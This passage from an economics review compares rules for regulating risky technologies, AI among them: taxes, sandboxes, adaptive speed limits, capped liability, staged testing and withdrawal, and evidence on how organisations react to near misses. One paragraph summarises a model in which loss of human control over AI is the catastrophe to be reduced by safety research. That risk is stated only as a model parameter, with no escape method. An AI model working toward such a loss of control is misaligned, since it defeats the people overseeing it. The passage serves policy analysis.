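Firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. In the table, they finish adopting about 13 years too soon if the technology grows slowly and about 19 years too soon if it grows quickly.

A tax on using the technology can correct this. The right tax for each sector is the part of the expected damage that its firms don't bear. In year 30, the firm in the sector with damage of three times output expects a loss of 15 and a gain of 20 from adopting the slower-growing technology, so it adopts. A tax of 14 raises its expected cost to 29, so it waits. Over time, the tax rises with the possible damage and falls as a disaster becomes less likely. It eventually falls to zero if society learns fast enough.

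This tax avoids the problem that taxes had when the firm's learning was private. Everybody in Acemoglu and Lensman's model sees the same evidence, so the regulator knows what each firm believes and can calculate the tax. The regulator still has to know the damage in every sector, and Acemoglu and Lensman doubt that it usually would.

A single tax for the whole economy requires less information, but it cannot change the order in which sectors adopt the technology. The sectors whose own firms have the least to lose still go first. This order is wrong if those sectors' use of the technology is especially harmful to other people. Acemoglu and Lensman mention AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms.

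Acemoglu and Lensman propose what they call a regulatory sandbox for such cases. Sectors with low damage can adopt whenever they like, while the others have to wait until a set date. They prove that some sandbox improves on having no regulation whenever, in every sector, firms bear less than the full damage. A sandbox together with a general tax does better than either alone, because the sandbox corrects the order in which sectors adopt and the tax slows adoption within it.

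### When only use teaches

Soon after the paper appeared, Marginal Revolution's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a post on an economics blog, objected that early adoption might help people learn, especially if it is selective. It also mentioned rival nations, which can make delay a greater disadvantage. Acemoglu and Lensman name learning from early adoption as a subject for future work, and add that early adoption might also increase the risk.

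*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024; journal version 2025) models a case in which society can learn whether AI is harmful only by using it. The model has two periods, and society chooses what share of the economy uses AI in each. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it then.

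Suppose that in each period full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 and, if AI is harmful, damage of 3. Society values the second period at 90 percent of the first. If society could learn nothing about whether AI is harmful, it should adopt AI whenever the chance of harm is below one third.

If society can reverse adoption, it should use AI everywhere in the first period as long as the chance of harm is at most 49 percent. Society expects to lose in that period when the chance is above one third, but it learns whether AI is harmful and can abandon it if it is.

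If society cannot reverse adoption, it learns more by using AI more widely but can do less with what it learns. When a share x of the economy uses AI, harm shows up with probability x, and the discovery protects only the remaining 1 − x. The product x · (1 − x) is largest at one half. With z for the chance of harm, b for the benefit, D for the damage and β for the weight on the second period, the best share is

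x = 1/2 + (b − z · D) / (2 · β · z · (D − b)),

up to a maximum of 1, as long as adoption is worthwhile at all. An optimistic society goes above one half and a pessimistic one stays below.

The table gives the share of the economy that should use AI in the first period. In the third column, laboratories have a 50 percent chance of discovering the harm during that period, whatever the level of use. The table corrects algebra errors in the January 2024 version of Gans's paper, which occur in both cases where the harm can be discovered only through use.

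| Chance that AI is harmful | Nobody learns, irreversible | Time teaches, irreversible | Use teaches, irreversible | Use teaches, reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 0% | 59% | 100% |
| 35% | 0% | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 55% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a 30 percent chance of harm, delay is the right choice if society learns about the risk simply as time passes. Waiting gives up an expected benefit of 0.1 in the first period and avoids an expected loss of 0.27 in the second. If society learns only by using AI, waiting teaches it nothing and gives a total expected payoff of 0.09, compared with 0.28 from adopting AI in 59 percent of the economy and 0.19 from adopting it everywhere.

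Gans therefore agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that an optimistic society should hold back somewhat when adoption is irreversible. He disagrees about the pessimistic society, which he thinks may have to adopt AI to learn whether its pessimism is right. He also thinks that learning by use is the more realistic assumption for many of AI's effects. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, the journal's summary of the article, lists misinformation, the disruption of education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess before people use the technology.

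Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same outside the laboratory. They work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change people's behaviour once everybody uses it.

His argument is strongest for harms that begin small. A school district that tries an AI tutor can discover that pupils learn less and warn everyone else. But if the first sign of danger is a catastrophe, partial adoption may reveal the danger only after most of the damage is done.

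### A speed limit when both time and use teach

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning and again assume that the firm knows more than its regulator. In each period, the firm chooses a technology level at least as high as the last and receives a payoff that depends on its choice.

The regulator sets a cap for each period the same way it sets an adaptive limit, except that it works out a path over time instead of a single stopping level. A firm that went slowly in one period can catch up in the next.

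This two-year example uses the drug company's original table, with the payoffs arriving each year. With 100, 1,000 or 10,000 patients, society gains 10, 18 or 24 a year if the drug is safe and loses 10, 30 or 60 a year if it is dangerous. The company bears half of the harm. Society and the company both start with an 80 percent belief that the drug is safe, and both value second-year payoffs at 90 percent of first-year payoffs. A public laboratory study will report at the end of the first year. It never identifies a safe drug as dangerous, but it may miss a dangerous one.

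| Share of dangerous drugs the study catches | Cap in year 1 | Cap in year 2 after a clean result | Cap in year 2 after an alarm | Regulator's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 patients | 1,000 patients | No alarm possible | 16.0 |
| 50% | 1,000 patients | 10,000 patients | 1,000 patients | 17.6 |
| 90% | 100 patients | 10,000 patients | 100 patients | 20.6 |

If the study catches none of the dangerous drugs, the regulator has no reason to slow the company down, and the speed limit amounts to a fixed cap of 1,000 patients. If it catches half of them, the regulator lets the company treat 1,000 patients immediately but makes it wait for the result before treating more.

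A study that catches 90 percent of dangerous drugs also justifies more caution in the first year. If the regulator holds the company at 100 patients instead of 1,000, society loses an expected 2.4 in the first year. But there is an 18 percent chance that the study will find a danger, in which case society will lose 10 in the second year instead of 30. This reduces the expected loss by 0.9 · 0.18 · 20, or about 3.2. The regulator should hold the company at 100 patients whenever the study catches more than two thirds of dangerous drugs.

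Even with a perfect study, the regulator here would start with 100 patients rather than wait at level zero. The drug is probably safe, so the first year's benefits are worth more than the extra protection from waiting.

### Why the speed limit is robust

The paper's first theorem is that this speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case result across everything the firm might learn, whether or not the regulator knows the firm's preferences. The next table shows how the limit performs with the 90 percent study. In the second row, the developers of 25 of every 200 dangerous drugs learn of the danger from private tests before the first year. The other companies become 82 percent sure that their drugs are safe, so they would treat 10,000 patients immediately if nobody stopped them.

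| Company | Regulator's payoff with the speed limit | Regulator's payoff without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only what the regulator knows | 20.6 | 19.7 |
| Has the private test | 21.2 | 16.5 |
| Bears a tenth of the harm, no private knowledge | 20.6 | 13.7 |
| Knows the truth from the start | 25.3 | 36.5 |

The speed limit never yields less than 20.6, but it causes a large loss if the company already knows whether a drug is safe. The company would then never develop a dangerous drug, so the limit would only keep safe ones from most of their patients for a year.

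The proof begins like the one for a hard limit. Then it must again show that the regulator loses nothing when the firm stays below the caps.

This is harder than before because a firm may now go slowly for a second reason. Suppose that, after bad news, the company thinks the drug is only 35 percent likely to be safe, and it expects to learn the truth by the second year. Treating 100 patients would bring it an expected gain of 0.25 this year. But it cannot reduce the number of patients later, so if the drug is dangerous, it will face the same loss again next year. That adds an expected loss of 2.9, so the company treats nobody yet. If it did treat 100 patients, the regulator would expect to lose 3 this year and a further 5.9 next year, so the regulator has even more reason to wait.

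Koh and Sanguanmoo prove in general that whenever the firm gains by going slower than the cap, the regulator gains at least as much, after adjusting for the units of utility. They start with the last period, where there is no more information to wait for and the earlier argument about hard limits applies. Then they work backwards, adding the benefit of a lower level now to the benefit of entering the next period at a lower level. They also have to show that a firm that enters a period at a lower level never overtakes one that enters at a higher level, since otherwise going slowly could lead to more risk later.

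### Would the regulator keep to the speed limit?

According to the second theorem, the adaptive speed limit is the only robust rule that the regulator would keep to without binding itself in advance. This holds for technologies with a finite number of levels, leaving aside payments that don't affect what the firm does. The test is the same one used for the hard limit, applied after any sequence of events.

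As with the hard limit, any other robust rule can differ from the caps only by rewarding the firm for going further, and the regulator would later do better to cancel that reward. Koh and Sanguanmoo apply this reasoning first to the last period and the highest level, then to each earlier choice in turn. This removes every reward and leaves only the caps, with no charge below them.

Under the theorem, the regulator must respond to its own evidence as well as resist the firm. If it kept the cap at 100 patients after a clean result, it would give up benefits it now expects to exceed the harm. Like a reward, a speed limit that never rises would fail the test because the regulator would want to change it.

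### Time to reduce the danger

Slower growth can also give people time to make the technology safer. Governments can pass laws, doctors can develop vaccines, and researchers can find ways to control AI systems. In the models so far, waiting can reveal that a technology is dangerous but can't make it safer.

Koh and Sanguanmoo describe an extension in which a dangerous technology may become safe, at a lower rate when its level is higher. The regulator again works out its own best path, allowing for this possibility, and sets caps based on it. They state that both theorems still hold but don't give a separate proof.

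In the two-year example, suppose there is no laboratory study, but researchers have a 25 percent chance of making a dangerous drug safe during the first year if only 100 people take it. The belief that the drug is safe then rises to 85 percent by the second year, high enough for the regulator to allow 10,000 patients. Starting with 100 patients gives an expected value of 16.3. If researchers had no chance of fixing the drug once 1,000 people were taking it, allowing 1,000 patients in both years would give 16.0, slightly less than the slower start. But if they could fix it just as easily at 1,000 patients, the company should treat 1,000 in the first year and 10,000 in the second, for an expected value of 18.7. The regulator would still wait before allowing 10,000 patients, but the time needed for research would not be a reason to start with only 100.

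Gans notes that measures to reduce the harm can also replace learning. If society can repair most of the damage, it has less reason to wait for laboratory evidence or to hurry adoption to find the harm early.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) quantifies the choice between slowing down and putting more computing power into safety research. He models one AI company that divides its computing power between research that makes its models more capable, research that makes them safer, and services for customers. The model covers the 18 months in which AI progresses from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control. At full speed, the company uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers.

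More computing power for safety has to come from either serving customers or capability research. Taking it from customers gives them less service but keeps new capabilities on schedule. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge longer to accumulate before each new capability arrives. But customers then wait longer for better models, and everybody spends longer at each dangerous level. Because total computing power keeps growing, halving the share for capability research would delay the end of the period by only about four months.

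The regulator in the model minimizes the probability of catastrophe. It can withhold at most 11.5 percent of the services customers would have received during the 18 months, or about 2.1 months of average service, and it can delay no capability by more than 12 months. Gan finds that taking the computing power from customers and using most of it early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. In a more optimistic version, the probability falls from 25 to 14 percent. The best rule he tested that could also slow capability research lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

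In this scenario, most of the achievable safety comes from doing more safety research and very little from slowing down. This result depends on how much of capability research's computing power customers can use once that research ends. If they can use all of it, they lose a lot when the research finishes late. Gan calculates that slowing capability research becomes the way to gain extra safety with the smaller sacrifice if customers would receive less than 63.5 percent of that computing power, or if capability research starts with a share above about 64 percent. He cites one leading AI company's 2026 accounts, which show that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. Based on those accounts, slowing capability research would require the smaller sacrifice.

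The 75 percent starting probability comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes his results as a conditional scenario, not an estimate. The model uses a 12-month deadline in place of a rival company that reacts. Gan assumes that the regulator can see and enforce how the company uses its computing power, that safety knowledge never becomes outdated, and that the danger ends once AI outperforms the best experts. He also set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the beginning would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. The choice between slowing down and taking computing power from customers therefore depends partly on an assumption about how much a year of delay would improve safety.

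## Can liability, testing before release and later withdrawal do the same job?

A regulator needs a limit because the firm's interests differ from the regulator's. Liability can remove that difference by making the firm pay for harm afterwards. In the first drug example, the company bore only half the harm. If it also had to pay for the other half (5, 15 or 30, depending on the level), its payoffs would equal society's in every row of the table. The company and the regulator would then agree whatever they believed about the drug's safety.

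Making the firm pay for the actual damage is not enough to align its choices with the regulator's if the firm is also less risk-averse. In the example with constant absolute risk aversion, the firm's coefficient was 0.5 and the stricter regulator's was 1.2. The firm would make the regulator's choices if all its stakes, both gains and losses, were 2.4 times as large, because 0.5 · 2.4 = 1.2. Liability can raise only the losses, so it would have to make them more than 2.4 times as large. At level 2, where society loses 2 if the technology is dangerous, the firm would have to lose about 5.

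### When the firm cannot pay

Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to a firm that can pay no more than M. If the technology is dangerous, the regulator counts more harm than the firm does, and the difference is d times the level squared. The firm therefore owes d · l², but pays only the smaller of d · l² and M. Its interests match the regulator's up to the level

l = √(M/d).

With M = 100 and d = 1, this is level 10. At level 20, the firm would owe 400 and still pay 100. A firm that could pay four times as much would match the regulator's interests only up to twice the level. (The 2024 text at one point adds the payment to the firm's payoff instead of subtracting it.)

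The firm may not stop at or below that level. In the earlier example with proportional gains and losses, d is 0.05, so a cap of 100 makes the two sides' payoffs equal up to about level 45. At a belief of 0.91 that the technology is safe, both expect their highest payoff in that range, about 0.6, at level 11. But above level 45 the firm's liability stops growing, and its expected payoff rises again by 0.10 per level. At level 100 it reaches 0.10 · 100 − 0.09 · 100 = 1.0, which is more than the firm expects at level 11. If the technology can go that far, the firm will continue to level 100, even though it expects a loss at some of the levels in between. The regulator then expects −35, the same as with no liability.

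The next table shows how much the firm must be able to pay before it will stop where the regulator wants, assuming the technology can reach level 100 and the firm expects to learn nothing more.

| Belief that the technology is safe | Regulator wants to stop at | Amount the firm must be able to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 11 | 105 |
| 92% | 25 | 219 |
| 93% | 43 | 337 |
| 94% | 67 | 444 |
| 94.9% | 96 | 499 |

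A firm that can pay 150 will stop at level 11 if it is 91 percent sure of safety. If a clean record makes it 92 percent sure, it will go to level 100, although the regulator would stop it at 25. The more confident the firm becomes, the less it expects to pay, so only a larger possible payment will restrain it. The firm will agree with the regulator at every belief only if it can pay the full 500 it would owe at level 100.

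Capped liability can still be useful alongside a hard limit. Suppose the regulator keeps the cap of 100 and sets the limit at level 45. Below the limit, the firm pays for all the harm the regulator counts, so it stops where the regulator would, whatever it has learned. The regulator gets at least 0.6, the same guarantee as with a limit at level 11 and no liability. If the firm knows from the start whether the technology is safe, the regulator expects 41 with the combination and only 10 with the level 11 limit alone.

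This requires the harm to appear while the firm still exists and a court to be able to trace it to the firm. The firm must also have 100 left after its own losses, which would be about 400 at level 45. Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that their case for a hard limit applies to whatever gap liability leaves, but they leave the best combination of liability and other charges to future work. They assume that the firm's expected payoff has a single peak at each belief. Capped liability can violate this assumption, and it does here. The guarantee still holds, because not paying for some of the harm only gives the firm more reason to continue, so the regulator still agrees whenever the firm stops early.

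### A firm that doesn't expect to pay

A firm with plenty of money may also ignore liability because it thinks the harm is unlikely. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies an AI firm that is more optimistic than its regulator. The two disagree even though the firm has no secret evidence, and the regulator can't tell how optimistic the firm is.

The model has two periods. In the first, the firm releases its AI to some share of the population. As in Gans's model, wider use makes public evidence about the harm more likely. In the second period, the firm can release the AI to everyone or withdraw it, and withdrawal ends the harm.

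Suppose each user gains 10 per period from the AI, which the firm collects as the price. Each user also causes harm to other people, worth 0 if the AI is safe and 40 if it is dangerous. The regulator thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it is safe, so it expects society to lose 14 per user in the first period. But a test on a share x of the population has a probability of √x of revealing the truth, and society could then use the AI only if it is safe. If both periods count equally, the regulator wants to maximize

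−14 · x + 4 · √x,

where the 4 is the 40 percent chance of safety times the gain of 10. The best test covers 2.0 percent of the population.

The table shows what firms with different beliefs would do under three rules. The expected-harm charge uses the regulator's belief, so it is 24 per user in the first period and becomes 0 or 40 if the test reveals the truth.

| Firm's belief that its AI is safe | Tested share if the firm pays for actual harm | Tested share if it pays for expected harm | Tested share if the regulator caps the test |
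|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 60% | 25% | 4.6% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 100% | 8.2% | 2.0% |

A firm that is 80 percent sure of safety expects to pay only 8 per user for actual harm. It earns 10, so it releases the AI to everybody at once. The expected-harm charge removes most of this problem, but the firm still tests too widely because it expects good results, followed by a profitable release. The regulator expects a test on 8.2 percent of the population to do so much harm that it is no better than no test.

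The regulator could correct the charge for each firm's optimism if it knew how optimistic the firm was. It can't rely on asking, because more optimistic firms would pay more, so every firm would claim to be pessimistic. If the regulator sets a single charge for all firms, some tests will be too large and others too small, and it can only balance one error against the other.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-stage rule instead. The regulator caps the test at the size it thinks best, then either approves the AI for everyone or orders the firm to withdraw it. The firm earns money on every test user, so it tests up to the cap whatever it believes about the AI's safety. The rule reaches the best outcome given the regulator's beliefs, so it will be too strict if the regulator is too pessimistic.

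Their result against charges covers only charges proportional to the number of users. They also describe a charge that takes all of the firm's revenue unless the test has exactly the right size. This works as well as the cap, but it is effectively a cap itself.

### What the two-stage rule needs

The rule depends on the regulator seeing the same test results as the firm, and on every firm being at least as optimistic as the regulator. A more pessimistic firm that bore part of the harm might test on fewer people than the regulator wanted, and a cap would not make it test on more. Tests have no fixed cost in the model, so even a very small test is worth running.

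Withdrawal also has to work. Guerreiro and colleagues model an irreversible release by giving the second period no weight, so the regulator has no use for test results and either allows or forbids release at the start. This seems too pessimistic about testing, because the first users' experience could still protect everyone else. In the example, if the test users could never stop using the AI but nobody else had to start, the best test size would fall from 2.0 to 0.5 percent of the population.

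The two-stage rule does not depend on how much the firm can pay. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues cap each period's payment at the firm's revenue and assume that the firm and the regulator agree about the risk. Charges for actual harm fail even with this agreement, because the firm ignores harm beyond the cap. Charges for expected harm lead to the right decision in the second period, but the firm tests on too many people in the first. The two-stage rule still gives the best result.

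They accept that liability works well if firms know much more than regulators, the two largely agree about the risk, and courts can enforce payment. A firm may even choose to test on a small group if it bears part of the harm. They see Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example, but one release does not show how often firms will run such tests or whether the tests will be cautious enough.

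### Approval, withdrawal and the firm's share of the benefit

Making firms pay for harm can also discourage useful work if they bear a larger share of the harm than they capture of the benefit. The earlier models leave this out, but *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) allows for it.

In their model, a firm first pays for tests of a product that may be good or bad for society. The tests gradually raise or lower everybody's belief that the product is good. The firm should give up if the belief falls to one cutoff and launch if it rises to another. People go on learning while the product is on the market, possibly at a different speed, and the firm should withdraw it if the belief falls to a third cutoff. Without regulation, the firm earns the same profit whether the product is good or bad, so it would launch immediately and never withdraw.

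Suppose a good product is worth 10 a year to society, a bad one costs society 30 a year, and the firm earns 4 a year from either. The regulator considers three levels of yearly liability for a bad product.

| Liability per year if the product is bad | Firm's payoff if good | Firm's payoff if bad | Belief the firm needs to stay on the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| 16 | 4 | −12 | 75% |
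| 34 | 4 | −30 | 88% |

The last column assumes nobody will learn anything more. In that case, society would accept a product only if it believed the product was at least 75 percent likely to be safe. Liability of 34 makes the firm bear the whole social loss, but the firm receives only 40 percent of the benefit, so it withdraws products society would want to keep.

With liability of 16, the firm withdraws at the right belief because it receives 40 percent of society's payoff in both cases. But it pays the full cost of testing. A test that costs 1 and is worth 2 to society is worth only 0.8 to the firm, so the firm doesn't run it. Henry and colleagues conclude that the firm gives up on some products too soon and launches others with too little evidence. The regulator can do better by setting liability below the level that gives the right withdrawal decision if the product initially looks unpromising,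 to encourage tests, and above that level if the product already looks good, to discourage a hasty launch.

A withdrawal order affects the firm differently from liability, even if the regulator gives it at the same belief at which the firm would have withdrawn the product under liability. The firm keeps its profits from a bad product until the order comes, so testing new products is more rewarding. The order also removes a product that was still making money. The firm can postpone that loss by launching later, with stronger evidence that the product is good, because the belief then has further to fall before the regulator orders withdrawal. If tests are cheap enough, the firm launches later than it would under liability.

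Under authorization, the regulator decides when the firm may launch and when it must withdraw, but the firm still decides how long to keep testing. A firm that would receive the whole benefit and bear none of the harm keeps testing products that society would abandon, while a firm that would receive only a small part of the benefit gives up too soon.

The best mix therefore depends on what share of the benefit goes to other people. If that share is below a certain threshold, the regulator should set the standards for launch and withdrawal at the levels best for society and add just enough liability to prevent excessive testing. If the share is above the threshold, the regulator should remove liability and make both standards more lenient, so that the firm has more to gain from testing.

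Henry and colleagues compare this with practice in the United States. Makers of ordinary products need little advance approval but face significant liability. Henry and colleagues consider the benefits of aircraft to others intermediate, and regulators combine lenient certification with liability for them. Drugs can bring large benefits to other people. Their makers go through clinical trials but rarely face liability.

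Drug regulation is only a loose match. Drugs take about 12 years from pre-clinical testing to approval, which does not look lenient, although regulators struggle to monitor them afterwards. In 2009, the Supreme Court decided in *Wyeth v. Levine* that federal approval does not protect drug makers from liability under state law, though it had given makers of medical devices that protection a year earlier in *Riegel v. Medtronic*. Covid vaccines fit better, since several governments promised the manufacturers legal indemnity and pressed regulators to approve the vaccines quickly.

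### When a firm prefers not to know

Approval and withdrawal work only if somebody looks for the harm. *Regulation and Responsible Innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2025) models a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its harm. More investigation makes the firm more likely to discover the harm but the product less likely to work. Everybody sees what the firm discovers.

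The regulator can act only after the product is on the market. If it knows how harmful the product is, it can ban it or allow it in return for a fine. If it doesn't know, it can investigate or try to ban the product without proof, but it can't impose a fine. The regulator cares about consumers and the fines it collects, but not about the profit the firm keeps.

Suppose a working product is worth 4 to the firm and 6 to consumers, and the harm is equally likely to be 2 or 16. If the regulator has no budget to investigate and can't ban the product without proof, a firm that doesn't know how large the harm is earns 4. A firm that does know earns at most 2 on average, because the regulator bans the product when the harm is 16. The firm would therefore rather not find out, even if finding out were free.

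The possibility of a ban without proof can change this. In the table, a firm that spends a share p of its resources on investigation discovers the harm with probability p and has a working product with probability 1 − p. The firm then investigates only if knowing the harm would more than double its expected profit from a working product.

| Chance that a ban without proof succeeds | Fine if the harm is 2 | Firm's profit if nobody knows the harm | Firm's average profit if everybody does | Share spent on investigation |
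|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0% |
| 87.5% | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 33% |
| 87.5% | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 2 | 50% |

The regulator can therefore encourage investigation by treating the firm harshly when it doesn't know whether its technology is safe and leniently when harm is proven. In the third row, a fine of 2 removes the firm's whole reason to investigate, even though it sounds fair for a harm of 2.

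If society could choose everything, it would have the firm spend one third of its resources on investigation. The firm does so in the second row, but the regulator usually bans products whose harm nobody knows, even though they are worth 10 − 9 = 1 on average. Society's expected payoff is 0.94, compared with 1.0 if the firm never investigates and the regulator lets every product through.

Figueroa and colleagues prove a more general version of this conflict. They find that if the rules lead the regulator to make efficient decisions after release, the firm has no reason to investigate before it. When the expected harm is small or moderate, an efficient regulator allows a product whose harm is unknown, so the firm can only lose by revealing the harm. When the expected harm is large, an efficient regulator bans such products, but the firm still earns nothing from proving that the harm is tolerable,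 because in their model the regulator makes enough effort to investigate only if it can take all the firm's profit as a fine.

The regulator's own investigations can also replace the firm's. In the last row of the table, if the regulator had a budget and a better than even chance of discovering the harm after release, the firm would leave investigation to the regulator and put everything into development. This may be efficient if the regulator can investigate cheaply. For new technologies that regulators find hard to understand, Figueroa and colleagues suggest banning products whose harm is still unknown after a limited investigation, and not punishing firms too severely for harms they themselves reveal.

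The firm in this model can't investigate in secret. If it could hide bad results, it would have more reason to investigate, but the regulator would mostly hear about good results.

### Why these models don't all recommend a hard limit

The models recommend different rules mainly because they give the regulator different information and different chances to step in.

| Model | What the regulator sees | When it acts | What withdrawal can undo | Recommended rule |
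|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Its own evidence, but not the firm's | At every level | Nothing, since the level can't fall | Hard or adaptive limit |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | The test results, but not the firm's optimism | Before the test and after it | All harm in the second period | Capped test, then approval or withdrawal |
| Henry and colleagues | All the evidence | Before launch and while the product is on sale | All further harm | A mix that depends on who benefits |
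| Figueroa and colleagues | The harm, if the firm or the regulator discovers it | Only after release | Nearly all harm, since little happens during the investigation | Bans and fines that depend on the expected harm |

In the three models without a hard limit, the firm has no private evidence about the harm when the regulator decides, so the regulator can respond to the evidence directly. These models also assume much more about how evidence arrives. For example, Henry and colleagues' regulator can set its standards only if it knows how fast people learn before and after launch, while a regulator can set the hard limit without knowing this.

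The two-stage rule is similar to a hard limit. Its cap on the test limits how many people use the technology, and the regulator changes the cap when public evidence arrives, as it would change an adaptive limit. The main difference is that the two-stage rule can lower the number of users to zero. If users can't give up the technology, an order to withdraw can only stop new people from adopting it, and the two rules become almost the same.

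Liability is the only one of these instruments that uses evidence the regulator never sees. A firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to act on what it has learned. That reason is weakest for the rare and very large harms that the hard limit is meant for, because the firm could pay for only a small part of the damage.

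## Do organizations take more risk after a run of safe results?

The case for each of these rules depends on how firms respond to evidence. If real firms behave like the one in Koh and Sanguanmoo's worst case, we should expect them to take more risk the longer they go without an accident, and to stop abruptly when they get proof of danger. We should also expect the gap between the level of risk they want and the level their regulator wants to widen as they go longer without an accident.

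The last prediction is less general than the others. It holds in the example with constant absolute risk aversion, but the drug company and its regulator stop disagreeing once both are confident enough.

Most of the research concerns the first prediction, usually through studies of near misses rather than long accident-free periods. It gives fair evidence that people take more risk after a lucky escape. But many of these people seem to be making a mistake, whereas the firm in the models takes more risk because it reasons correctly.

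### What a near miss should teach

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. Suppose that a safe rocket design has a near miss on 2 percent of its flights and never has an accident, while a dangerous design has a near miss on 20 percent and an accident on 2 percent. If an engineer who is 90 percent sure that a design is safe sees a near miss, that confidence should fall to 47 percent, because near misses are ten times as common with the dangerous design. About ten uneventful flights would bring it back to 90 percent.

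A second engineer records only that there was no accident, and their belief rises slightly, to 90.2 percent. Both engineers applied Bayes' rule correctly, but the second left out most of the evidence.

A close call is evidence that a design is dangerous only if dangerous designs have close calls more often than safe ones do. It may even be reassuring if it shows that a backup works. Researchers studying near misses therefore have to establish what participants should have concluded from the event before calling people's reactions a bias.

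### The rover experiments

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure. An organization that judges its managers this way gives them little reason to report or correct decisions that nearly caused a disaster.

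In the next experiments, participants operated a simulated Mars rover whose wheels could be damaged. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone data on the chance of failure, but gave only one group a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

*How to Avoid Catastrophe*, a 2011 article for managers by Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, describes a rover experiment with the same task. Participants faced a 95 percent chance of a severe sandstorm, which had a 40 percent chance of wrecking the wheels. Of those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed, 75 percent drove on, compared with 13 percent of the others.

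Whether this was rational depends on how firmly the participants believed the 40 percent figure. If they thought it came from five earlier storms, two of which had wrecked a rover's wheels, three more storms without damage would lower the estimate to two in eight, or 25 percent, and a careful person might well decide to drive. If they thought it came from 50 storms and 20 failures, three more safe storms would lower it only to 38 percent, which could hardly explain such a large change in behaviour.

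The choices alone do not settle this, but Dillon and Tinsley also distinguished the probability people calculate from the risk they feel. They considered Bayesian updating as an explanation and concluded that near misses lowered the felt risk without necessarily lowering the calculated probability. If that is right, the participants did not behave like the firm in the models, which goes further only because it now thinks danger is less likely.

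Dillon and Tinsley later tested whether a near miss changes people's general willingness to take risks (*Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, 2015). Participants faced a hurricane threat, and those who had read about an earlier near miss that did no damage were less likely to protect themselves. Their willingness to take risks was about the same as other participants', but they were more optimistic, and this optimism statistically accounted for part of the difference in protection. This points to a change in outlook rather than in preferences, although general optimism is not the same as a belief about one particular hurricane.

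Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, attributes the effect to base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how often something happens in general and too much to the case at hand. That would be a bias in the strict sense. In the rover experiment, participants would have given more weight to this rover's lucky history than to the 40 percent.

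### Why some near misses work as warnings

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) argues that a near miss can make people either more careless or more careful, depending on how they interpret it. People who see it as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and take fewer precautions. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracts this effect. The experiments covered households in the path of a hurricane, cruises in hurricane season and an oil rig threatened by a storm, and the participants varied in their real experience of such hazards.

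Visible damage makes it easier to see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened. A household may conclude that its house is well placed if a storm turns away at the last moment and leaves the street untouched. But if the storm brings down a tree a metre from the bedroom, the household can see what would have happened with slightly worse luck.

Even when a near miss shows obvious signs of danger, people may not learn enough from it. In this line of research, people who hear about such a near miss take about as many precautions as people who hear about none. The first engineer in the rocket example became much more worried after the close call. A vivid near miss seems to remove the false reassurance without adding the caution that the evidence might justify.

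The effect also doesn't appear everywhere. In *Near-losses in insurance markets*, Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019) found that near-losses didn't change how people individually valued insurance, but did change how much they offered and bought when they were unsure what others in the market would do. This is a problem for the view that a lucky escape simply makes people feel safer, since feeling safer should have changed their individual valuations too.

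Studies outside the laboratory are mixed as well. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes Dow and Cutter's research on two hurricanes in 1996. People in South Carolina had evacuated for Bertha, which then missed the state, but Dow and Cutter found no sign that residents took the later hurricane, Fran, less seriously. *Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* reports that surveyed residents saw less risk than before but planned more precautions. People who feel safer evidently don't always act less carefully. These residents may also have been right to see less risk if the fire had burned much of the nearby fuel.

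### What organizations do after accidents

Experiments with individuals show little about organizations, which have procedures, budgets and safety departments. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after their own accidents and those of other airlines. They also became safer after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without a clear warning. The study compared each airline with itself over time, so permanent differences between airlines could not produce these results.

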